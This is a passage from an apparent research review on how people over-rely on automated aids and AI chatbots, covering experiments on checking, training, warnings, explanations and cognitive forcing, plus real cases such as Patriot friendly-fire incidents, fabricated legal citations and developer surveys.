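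Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a broader attack in *Human factors and folk models*, arguing that complacency is a folk model, which replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. They also argued that it cannot be falsified and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. *The danger of losing situation awareness* illustrates this kind of circular reasoning with an imaginary exchange in which an operator is said to have lost track of the situation because he was complacent, and the evidence that he was complacent is that he lost track.

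In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had criticised: trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance. The argument is persuasive for trust. In the space-capsule experiments, students' trust recovered after a failure while their checking stayed more thorough, so trust and checking cannot be the same thing.

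The reply works less well for complacency, which is not one of the three. Complacency is also harder to defend, because the term combines a description of what someone did with a judgement that they should have done more.

One way to keep the concept of complacency is to calculate the right amount of monitoring and compare it with what people do. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did this for a flight simulation, using previously published data. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than they could have, which supports the charge of complacency. But they became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made them less so. In the model, the best monitoring strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was, whereas p × d × L falls as a tool improves. The two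 needn't conflict, since they describe different tasks, but whether people count as complacent can depend heavily on the standard used.

The critics are right that investigators shouldn't infer complacency from a missed failure, but they go too far if they mean that nobody can be at fault for checking too little. The flight-simulator students thought about 18 percent of their aid's directives were wrong, and a glance at a gauge would have exposed nearly all the wrong ones. By their own estimate, looking was worthwhile unless a glance set them back by almost a fifth of the value of a correct response. It might have, since they were also tracking a moving target, but that seems unlikely for most of them.

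Aerossurance also describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a human-factors specialist, to stop labelling people "complacent" and instead ask whether they perceived the risk and, if so, whether they accepted it. In 2015 a British track team near Doncaster had a near miss with a train while walking back from a job without having the line closed. They had already made the walk safely once that day and assumed it would be fine again. One safe walk is very weak evidence, because a team facing a 1 in 100 risk would still get through safely 99 times in 100. They underestimated p when L was several deaths. That explanation is more useful than calling them complacent, although the team agreed that they had been.

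### Do people respond to the cost of checking?

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, even roughly, they should accept fewer wrong outputs when checking is easier or errors have worse consequences. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants saw a maze and had to say which exit it led to. A simulated AI suggested an answer that was usually right, and participants could check it by tracing the path themselves.

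When the AI gave only its answer, people accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, presumably because a larger maze takes longer to trace. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's proposed route was highlighted, since a wrong route visibly passed through a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve alone. It also made no clear difference in medium-sized mazes, although the researchers had predicted it would. A written list of turns was less effective than highlighting and no better than giving no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 people, the route changed colour where it first crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

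In another experiment, 114 people each solved some of the largest mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger, but the researchers estimated that highlighting the route reduced overreliance considerably more than raising the bonus did.

The checking rule suggests that much of the overreliance in the one-cent mazes was sensible. The basic pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If the AI is wrong about one time in five and tracing the path always reveals the error, a check is worth ten cents, or half a minute's pay, when the bonus is 50 cents. When the bonus is one cent, a check is worth about half a second's pay. Nobody can trace a 50-by-50 maze in half a second, so participants who checked for a one-cent bonus must have had another reason, such as wanting to do the job properly.

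Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable feature of human thinking. Their results clearly show that it responds to the effort of checking and the reward for doing so. They don't show that people choose well, because a person could check a little more when the stakes rise and still check far too little. The effort explanation also fits the maze tasks better than the capsule experiments, where some students made the effort to open every reading but didn't take in what it said.

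### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested incentives with a chatbot that people could consult or ignore. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces their own reasoning. They distinguish this from offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while staying in charge of the rest.

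Participants answered seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random.

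In the first study, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71 percent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened it for just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

The 80 percent figure overstates how much reasoning people surrendered. Participants without the chatbot got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, probably often by giving the same tempting answer. Someone who already thought the ball cost ten cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having followed it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is better evidence of the harm.

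Following the chatbot was not obviously a mistake either. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) points out that participants didn't know it was set to give wrong answers. Someone who can solve fewer than half of these puzzles does better by copying any source that is right more often than they are, and most people would expect a modern chatbot to be. Even this one was right about half the time, and the group that had it scored about five points higher overall than the group without it. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

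Their third study, with 450 people online, tested whether surrender would persist under better incentives. About half the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2 percent against 87.6, so they had become more discerning rather than more suspicious in general. Because the researchers introduced pay and feedback together, the study can't separate their effects.

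Even with pay and feedback, people followed 58 percent of the wrong answers they saw, and this time following them was harder to justify because the chatbot brought them no overall benefit. The paid group got 64.2 percent right on puzzles without the chatbot and 63.3 percent on puzzles with it. The control group got 42.4 percent right without the chatbot and gained about seven points from it.

That 58 percent should be read cautiously for two reasons. Each person had the chatbot for only six puzzles, and it gave wrong answers on about three of them, so people had little time to learn how unreliable it was. The stakes were also small. Thinking a puzzle through instead of copying the chatbot would earn only about three cents more on average, plus a slightly better chance in the lottery, even for someone who knew the chatbot was wrong half the time and had a 64 percent chance of solving the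 puzzle alone.

The second study fits the effort explanation less well. A 30-second limit per puzzle should have made checking harder, yet people followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72 percent) as without it (75 percent). An analysis pooling all three studies found more surrender relative to successful corrections under time pressure, but part of that shift came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer and then gave a different wrong one.

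It is also doubtful that people knew they were giving up accuracy to save effort. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, quotes Shaw as saying that users often slip into surrender without realising it. The confidence ratings support this. In the first study, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers by nearly 12 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. In the third, people were about as confident on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong as on those where it was right. Someone who knowingly skipped a check to save effort would have had reason to feel less sure of the answer.

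## Which kinds of training, warning and explanation change reliance?

Researchers have tried many ways of warning people that they may slip into accepting a chatbot's answers without noticing, from a 20-hour course for doctors to the single word "Verify" on a screen. General lessons about AI have done little in the experiments so far. Measures worked better when they gave people something specific, such as a failure of the function they would later rely on, or the source text behind an answer.

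Judging a training program, warning or explanation requires knowing both how often people accept the tool's wrong outputs and how often they reject its right ones. A warning that made people reject every output would eliminate overreliance but make the tool useless. Researchers have often published only the first of these figures.

### General lessons about AI

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, which they describe in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors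 into three of the six recommendations.

Three doctors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Across six cases, physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3 percent. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the group given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

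Physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. On the same assumption, physicians who had a flawed recommendation available still put the right diagnosis first about 62 percent of the time.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect physicians from a chatbot's errors. It can't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it, and untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. No group worked without the chatbot either, so part of the gap between the groups comes from correct advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other.

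Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, did compare trained and untrained people, though on a small scale and with a much shorter lesson. Their 36 participants were final-year high school students in Estonia. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT predicts the next word, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Everyone then worked through eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of a real ChatGPT answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

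Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9 percent in the other group. With so few students, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Students who had read the full text also rejected more of the right answers, 36.8 percent compared with 19.1 percent, and this difference was clearer.

The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious but no more discerning. Students who read the short introduction accepted right answers 25 points more often than wrong ones, while the gap was only about 14 points for those who read the full text.

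Rejecting a wrong answer from ChatGPT did not help the students much either, because they still had to solve the puzzle. They then chose from four other options and were right in 22 of 69 cases, or 32 percent. Guessing would have given 25 percent.

General suspicion would do more harm with a better tool, because more of the outputs that people reject would be right. If the same shifts carried over to a tool that gets 50 answers in 1,000 wrong, people would accept about four fewer wrong answers and reject about 168 more right ones.

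Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that the earlier experiments may not apply to chatbots, because their participants used simulated AI systems and may have trusted them differently. Chance could also explain much of the difference in results, because few students took part in the Estonian study.

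There is some evidence that people who know more about AI follow it less. According to Puppart and Aru, Jacobs and colleagues found in 2021 that clinicians with no familiarity with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as clinicians who were extremely familiar with it. But this figure alone doesn't show that the familiar clinicians relied on the AI more wisely, because a clinician who ignores an AI will also agree with it less often.

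Knowing about AI may also make people worse judges of their own work with it. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2024), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve logic problems from the American law-school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, participants overestimated their scores by about four points out of 20. Those who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. This is a correlation, and confident people may also rate their own knowledge of AI highly. Still, people who are confident they have used the tool well have little reason to check their answers.

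It makes sense that general lessons do so little, because learning that ChatGPT predicts the next word gives a student no more reason to doubt its answer to one puzzle than to another. The Estonian students who read the full text reported learning more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not noticeably more about its limitations, perhaps because they had already heard that it makes mistakes.

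### Teaching people about automation bias

A course can instead teach people about their own tendency to over-rely. Skitka tested this in the second experiment in the NASA report, with 144 students in the same flight simulator. A third received the usual instructions, which mentioned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map. Another third were told they must check every directive. The rest received the same order and also learned that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

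Students with the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six false directives. Those ordered to check followed 3.31, and those who had also learned about the bias followed 2.59.

Two other measures made no significant difference. One was the word "Verify", which half the students saw beside each directive. The other was a co-pilot, who was supposed to help watch the instruments; some students flew with one and others flew alone. The researchers also gave the co-pilot multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties, so the co-pilot often wasn't watching the instruments.

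Skitka reports that the students who learned about the bias did significantly better than both other groups. The published averages and standard deviations support this for the comparison with students given the usual instructions, but less well for the comparison with students ordered to check. If the groups were equal in size, the second gap, 0.72 directives, is only about one and a half times its standard error and could easily be chance. The order to check may also have had a benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. It is fairly safe to conclude that a lesson about the bias together with an order to check works better than a remark that checking is possible, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the lesson.

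The training did not affect omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce, whatever they had learned beforehand. The abstract of the journal version, Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000), also reports fewer commission errors after training and no change in omissions.

When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts the student to apply what she has learned, as with the cancers that software failed to mark. The lesson also doesn't increase the attention she can give to scanning the gauges.

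These results are further evidence that *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is too pessimistic when it states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The best-instructed students still followed 43 percent of the false directives, but commission errors fell by about a third after a few minutes of instruction, a reduction that a hospital or an airline might consider worthwhile.

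Nobody knows how long that improvement would have lasted, because the students began flying immediately after a five-minute practice session, while the lesson was still fresh. The lesson may also have made them slower or less willing to follow the aid's correct directives, but Skitka didn't report whether it did.

### Warnings about a named weakness

Warning people that a tool does a particular task badly can make them more likely to check its work, but it does not always do so. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which Chi B. Vu and colleagues told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both. Those who had heard the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify ChatGPT's summaries. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect,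 and few students checked the mathematics.

Some students told the researchers that they already trusted AI with mathematics when they arrived, and others said that the time limit left them less time to check. Vu concludes that competing pressures and trust in the tool overrode the message, and that "awareness alone isn't enough".

The effort of checking may also have mattered. A student can check a summary by comparing it with the source, but to check a difficult calculation she may have to do it herself, which she was using ChatGPT to avoid. Students may also have disbelieved the warning, with some justification, because chatbots have improved quickly at mathematics. When people are warned about a weakness that has since been fixed, they learn to ignore warnings.

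The Boston experiment is evidence only about whether students check the source. A student can open the source and still overlook the discrepancy, as the engineering students in the space-capsule experiments did with their readings.

Lower trust doesn't guarantee better reasoning either. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which participants read a misleading AI-written article. A warning beforehand about AI-generated information reduced their general trust in such information, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's content afterwards did reduce that influence, but only the warning and correction together removed it entirely.

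The correction worked because it identified what was wrong with the text people had just read. Providing a correction like that for every output would require someone to review every output first, which is the reviewer's job.

A warning is perhaps most useful when it names a condition that people can recognise. Puppart and Aru cite Chiang and Yin, who found in 2021 that overreliance fell significantly when people read a short warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. Someone who has read that warning can at least ask whether the case in front of her looks unusual.

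### Letting people see the tool fail

In the space-capsule experiments, students who had seen the aid make one wrong diagnosis were much less likely to follow another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), from the same Berlin laboratory, had already asked whether experience of one kind of failure protects people against a different kind. They used a similar simulated life-support system, with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke and then named the fault.

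The participants, all engineering students, were told that the aid could fail and warned to cross-check it. During training, about half of them saw it handle ten faults perfectly. For the others, it silently missed two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure, through feedback, that they noticed. The 23 students whose results counted then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before missing one.

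Eight of the ten students who had only heard that the aid could fail overlooked this fault, compared with two of the eleven who had experienced missed alarms in training. The groups were tiny, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The students who had experienced missed alarms had also been looking at the readings more often while everything seemed normal.

Three faults later, the aid missed another one. This time, the two groups did about equally well, with 22 and 18 percent overlooking it. Apparently the first group had learned as much from one real failure during the task as the second had from the training. The training was still useful, because outside a laboratory the first missed alarm may already cause damage.

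At the end, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it. Experiencing missed alarms made no difference. The students had learned that the alarm could fail but drew no conclusion about the diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which students saw false diagnoses during training instead. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they paid no more attention to the readings when no alarm was sounding.

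This was in one way a good result, because the students checked the part of the aid that had failed without becoming suspicious of everything. The Estonian high-school students seem to have become suspicious of everything. Lee and See would call the first response specific trust. The trainer, however, has to stage a failure of every function that matters, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. That is feasible for an aid that raises alarms and names faults, but a general chatbot has no fixed list of functions.

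Students also differed in how much they checked, whatever their training. Those who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings on the nine earlier faults, when the aid was right, compared with 49 percent for those who followed the false diagnosis. An employer could therefore spot poor checking before a tool fails by looking at how much people check when its outputs are correct.

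### Knowing why a tool errs, and where

Understanding the cause of a tool's errors can increase overreliance. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with an automated detector's help. The students considered the detector trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who had heard why it might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

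Explaining why a tool makes an error can make the error look like an understandable exception. A lawyer who learns that her research tool invents cases because it composes likely-looking text may feel that she now understands the tool, but the explanation helps her little unless she can tell, from the output or the question, when the tool is composing and when it is retrieving. The increased reliance in Dzindolet's experiments was not all bad, though. People who give up on a reliable aid after a few mistakes lose its benefits, and an explanation could persuade them to use it again.

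Knowing where a tool fails is more directly useful. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this knowledge a mental model of the AI's "error boundary", the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Their participants worked on a simulated assembly line, where they decided whether to accept an AI's recommendations about possibly defective objects and had to learn from experience when it was wrong. They learned this more easily when a simple rule described the failures, when the AI failed every time the rule applied, and when the objects had few features to track.

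So the most accurate AI isn't always the best one to work with. Suppose one tool errs on 4 percent of contracts, all of them with handwritten amendments, and another errs on 3 percent with no visible pattern. A paralegal who has noticed the pattern can catch most of the first tool's errors by checking the amended contracts. With the second tool, she has to check every contract or accept a 3 percent error rate.

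People can be told where an AI tends to fail instead of having to discover the pattern themselves. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera and colleagues tested descriptions of how well an AI performed on particular groups of cases, with 225 people judging fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them recognise the AI's failures and by encouraging them to rely on it where it was more accurate than they were. Few other measures in this literature have improved reliance in both ways.

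These results fit the paralegal example, in which knowing where errors cluster saved far more checking time than knowing how common they were. The approach works only if someone has measured the tool's performance on the relevant groups of cases and users can easily recognise those groups. Both conditions are realistic for a bird classifier but harder to meet for a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes. A chatbot's pattern of errors may also change with each new version.

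### Explanations and sources

An AI system can also explain each answer, but a fluent explanation often persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Many designers had hoped that explanations would show people when to believe an answer.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes an early test in which people judged whether claims were true, using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages retrieved by a search. Correct explanations helped, but people followed wrong ones too readily. People with only the retrieved passages judged 54 percent of the wrongly explained claims correctly, slightly more than the baseline of 49 percent. Some participants said that ChatGPT's explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said that they knew nothing about the topic and so would just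 trust the explanation.

The problem persists with newer systems. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study at Australia's national science agency, examined how people checked the output of a generative AI tool that extracts data from documents. Participants were given the full source text, retrieved passages, or an explanation from a language model. Those given explanations checked the output quickly but were less likely to detect errors. There were early signs that the problem was worse when the answers were complex.

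A language model's explanation is weak evidence that its answer is right, because the explanation may rest on the same error. A model that has misread a table will tend to justify its answer from the same misreading, much as a radiologist and an AI can be misled by the same shadow. The source document is unaffected by the misreading, so it provides an independent check.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers watched people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant first judged the answer correct, then checked sources and found the mistake. Participants' final answers agreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT in only four of 30 instances where they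 checked sources.

In a later, larger controlled experiment, explanations alone increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on people who take advice from AI. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contained an inconsistency. An explanation can therefore help by accident, when it exposes a contradiction that the reader can see. The highlighted maze routes that ran through a wall helped people in much the same way.

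Sources may have helped partly because readers trusted their reputation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suspect this, noting that participants in that kind of experiment opened a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen sources that contained correct information, so trusting them unread did no harm. With a chatbot, there is no guarantee that a cited source contains the information. When Alimardani's law students cited a real source for something it did not contain, a reader who recognised the source but did not check it would have been more confident in a false claim.

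Warren and colleagues put two evidence documents behind a button on the same screen, so participants didn't have to click through to another site. Each of the 208 participants looked at eight claims that an AI had labelled true or false. They mostly named the evidence as the most useful item on the screen, whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used it less when they also had a written explanation. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, and those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence, so the people who most needed the evidence were probably the least likely to use it.

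The wording of the question also affected reliance. In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people use an AI's advice, so they changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. An employer who wants independent judgements might prefer the original question.

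Romeo and Conti (2025) reached a similar view in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They found it more promising to get people to put effort into verification. Their review excluded conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their work on this subject, so it covers only part of the evidence.

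### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes people do some of their own thinking before they can accept a tool's answer, but gives them no new information about the tool. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These procedures reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

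People disliked these procedures, however, and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Staff who can choose their own software settings will probably switch such a feature off. The procedures also had larger benefits for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are less encouraging. Answering first made no overall difference for the participants who listened to heart sounds. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* highlights an experiment on three interventions, each of which reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task. They generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad, and under some conditions people became more confident after making bad decisions. The review concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, and that friction can shift reliance on good and bad advice alike without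 helping people tell them apart.

The Estonian puzzle experiment suggests a possible reason. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer of ChatGPT's wrong answers (correlation −0.41), but they also rejected more of its right ones (correlation 0.35). Nobody made these students slow down, and confusion about a puzzle may have made some of them both slower and less trusting. But if the pattern is causal, extra time mostly gives people more opportunity to find reasons for doubt, even when the answer is correct. In contrast, pay and immediate feedback together made Shaw and Nave's participants more discerning.

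Cognitive forcing is therefore more likely to help people who can work out the answer themselves. A senior radiologist who has to commit to a reading before she sees the AI's may have good reason to keep her own when the two disagree. A student who can't solve the puzzle may reject the tool's wrong answer and still give another wrong one. Forcing also takes the same effort on every case, including the great majority where a good tool is right, so it makes more sense for the kinds of case in which the tool is known to fail.

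The table sets out how each measure affected the two kinds of mistake. "Unclear" means that there is no usable figure.

| What people were given | Accepting wrong outputs | Rejecting right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of AI training (physicians) | Unclear, because nobody went untrained | Unclear |
| Short text about ChatGPT (high-school students) | 49% compared with 56%, possibly chance | Rose from 19% to 37% |
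| Order to check every directive (flight simulator) | 3.31 of 6 compared with 3.84, possibly chance | Unclear |
| Lesson about automation bias plus the order to check | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of 6; missed events unchanged | Unclear |
| Warning about a named weakness (Boston University) | More checking of summaries, no clear change for mathematics | Unclear |
| Missed alarms during training (life-support simulation) | Faults overlooked at the first missed alarm fell from 80% to 18%; false diagnoses followed unchanged | Unclear |
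| Reason why the aid errs (camouflaged soldiers) | Rose when the aid was unreliable | Probably fell |
| Description of where the AI fails (reviews, satellite images, birds) | Fell in some tasks | Fell in some tasks |
| Written explanation from the AI | Rose | Fell |
| Sources beside the answer | Fell | Unclear |
| Cognitive forcing | Fell in some experiments, no overall change in the heart-sound task | Can rise |

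## How do workplaces keep informed professionals relying on AI?

Training, warnings and forcing procedures are meant to change how the user behaves. But at work, users rarely decide how much time they have, whether their software comes with AI switched on, or who bears the consequences when an answer is wrong. An employer who trains staff to check an AI's output and then doubles the amount they have to check may end up with less checking than before.

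Evidence on these influences is mostly weaker than experimental evidence, because organisations rarely record why someone skipped a check. One of the best documented cases predates ChatGPT by nearly twenty years.

### Missile crews trained to trust the software

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly jets and killed all three people aboard. The software had classified the first, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radars, and the second, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

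The Army had reason to expect such errors. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that earlier tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the separate equipment for telling friend from foe had also performed poorly in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

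Official investigators traced the shootings largely to how the Army had set up the work. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained mainly to recognise threats rather than false alarms, and they lacked the communications links that would have shown them more of the air traffic. The American task force found that the Army ran the system largely automatically and had trained operators to trust its software. That makes sense under heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen.

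These causes are documented, but the published findings don't establish that the crews knew how often the software misclassified aircraft. The Army as an organisation knew about the flaw and still trained the crews to trust the system. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this looks more like abuse of automation by those who deployed it than misuse by the crews.

### How often lawyers are caught

False court citations are far more numerous than the Patriot shootings, though nobody has investigated them as thoroughly. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database that Scientific American cited. It counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had reached 2,334,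 according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

In the spring, Charlotin told Scientific American that the number of decisions had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter. It now seems to be falling. He has logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

Some of that fall may only reflect delays in recording. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, it now holds 1,390 decisions from this year and 944 from earlier years. More than 200 of the earlier decisions must have been added after the December count, and the figures for the most recent quarters will probably also grow as late entries are added.

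Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right, there may be fewer false citations to catch even though lawyers check no more than they did. The trend is not the same everywhere. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's total of suspected and confirmed cases rose from 76, in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), to 100 less than eight weeks later, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

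These totals don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. But AI use is common among young lawyers. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, who are mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

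### Why lawyers skip the check

Most cases of AI-tainted court filings involve people representing themselves, who are not informed professionals. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases up to October 2025 involving lawyers or paralegals. Of the 129 firms and public offices responsible, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40 percent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers.

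Pfefferkorn suggests that these lawyers use AI because they have heavy caseloads and little support, which is plausible, but her figures can't prove it. As she notes, small practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would make up much of any list of lawyers' mistakes. Large firms may also have staff who catch false citations before filing, so their lawyers could rely on AI just as heavily without appearing in the database. And in many of the cases she read, the lawyer had not understood that the tool could invent things.

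Court records sometimes document why lawyers relied on AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the lawyers said their limited research subscription made it hard to find federal precedents, so they used ChatGPT. When the court and opposing counsel challenged the results, the lawyers submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

In a more recent case, described in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a lawyer's clerk warned him that his first draft contained fabricated quotations. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. Seven quotations in it were still false or misrepresented. The judge fined him $1,000 and wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse". The court's order records that he had believed the output was accurate,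 whereas a deadline was to blame in the Alabama attorney's case.

### Programmers who use what they don't trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. The share who use AI rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Yet in the 2025 survey, 46 percent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and only 33 percent trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

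Stack Overflow (2026) found in a survey with 30,903 responses that 87 percent of developers had some trust in AI output. It compared this with 31 percent the year before, but the figures aren't comparable because the answer options changed. The most popular answer in 2026, at 48 percent, was that they trust AI when they can easily verify the output. Many of the people who expressed distrust in 2025 could have chosen that answer too. Only 7 percent trusted AI for many tasks including important work decisions, and 12 percent did not trust it for most work.

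Developers with these views can use AI heavily without contradicting themselves. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73 percent of those who use AI coding assistants use them daily. When they develop with AI, 67 percent use it to write code in areas they know well, and only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. They seem to use AI mostly where its errors are easier to find and do less damage. The survey doesn't show whether they check the output they say they can verify.

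### Do the tools save time?

Employers and staff often accept a tool's errors because they expect it to save time, and they can be wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24 percent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI.

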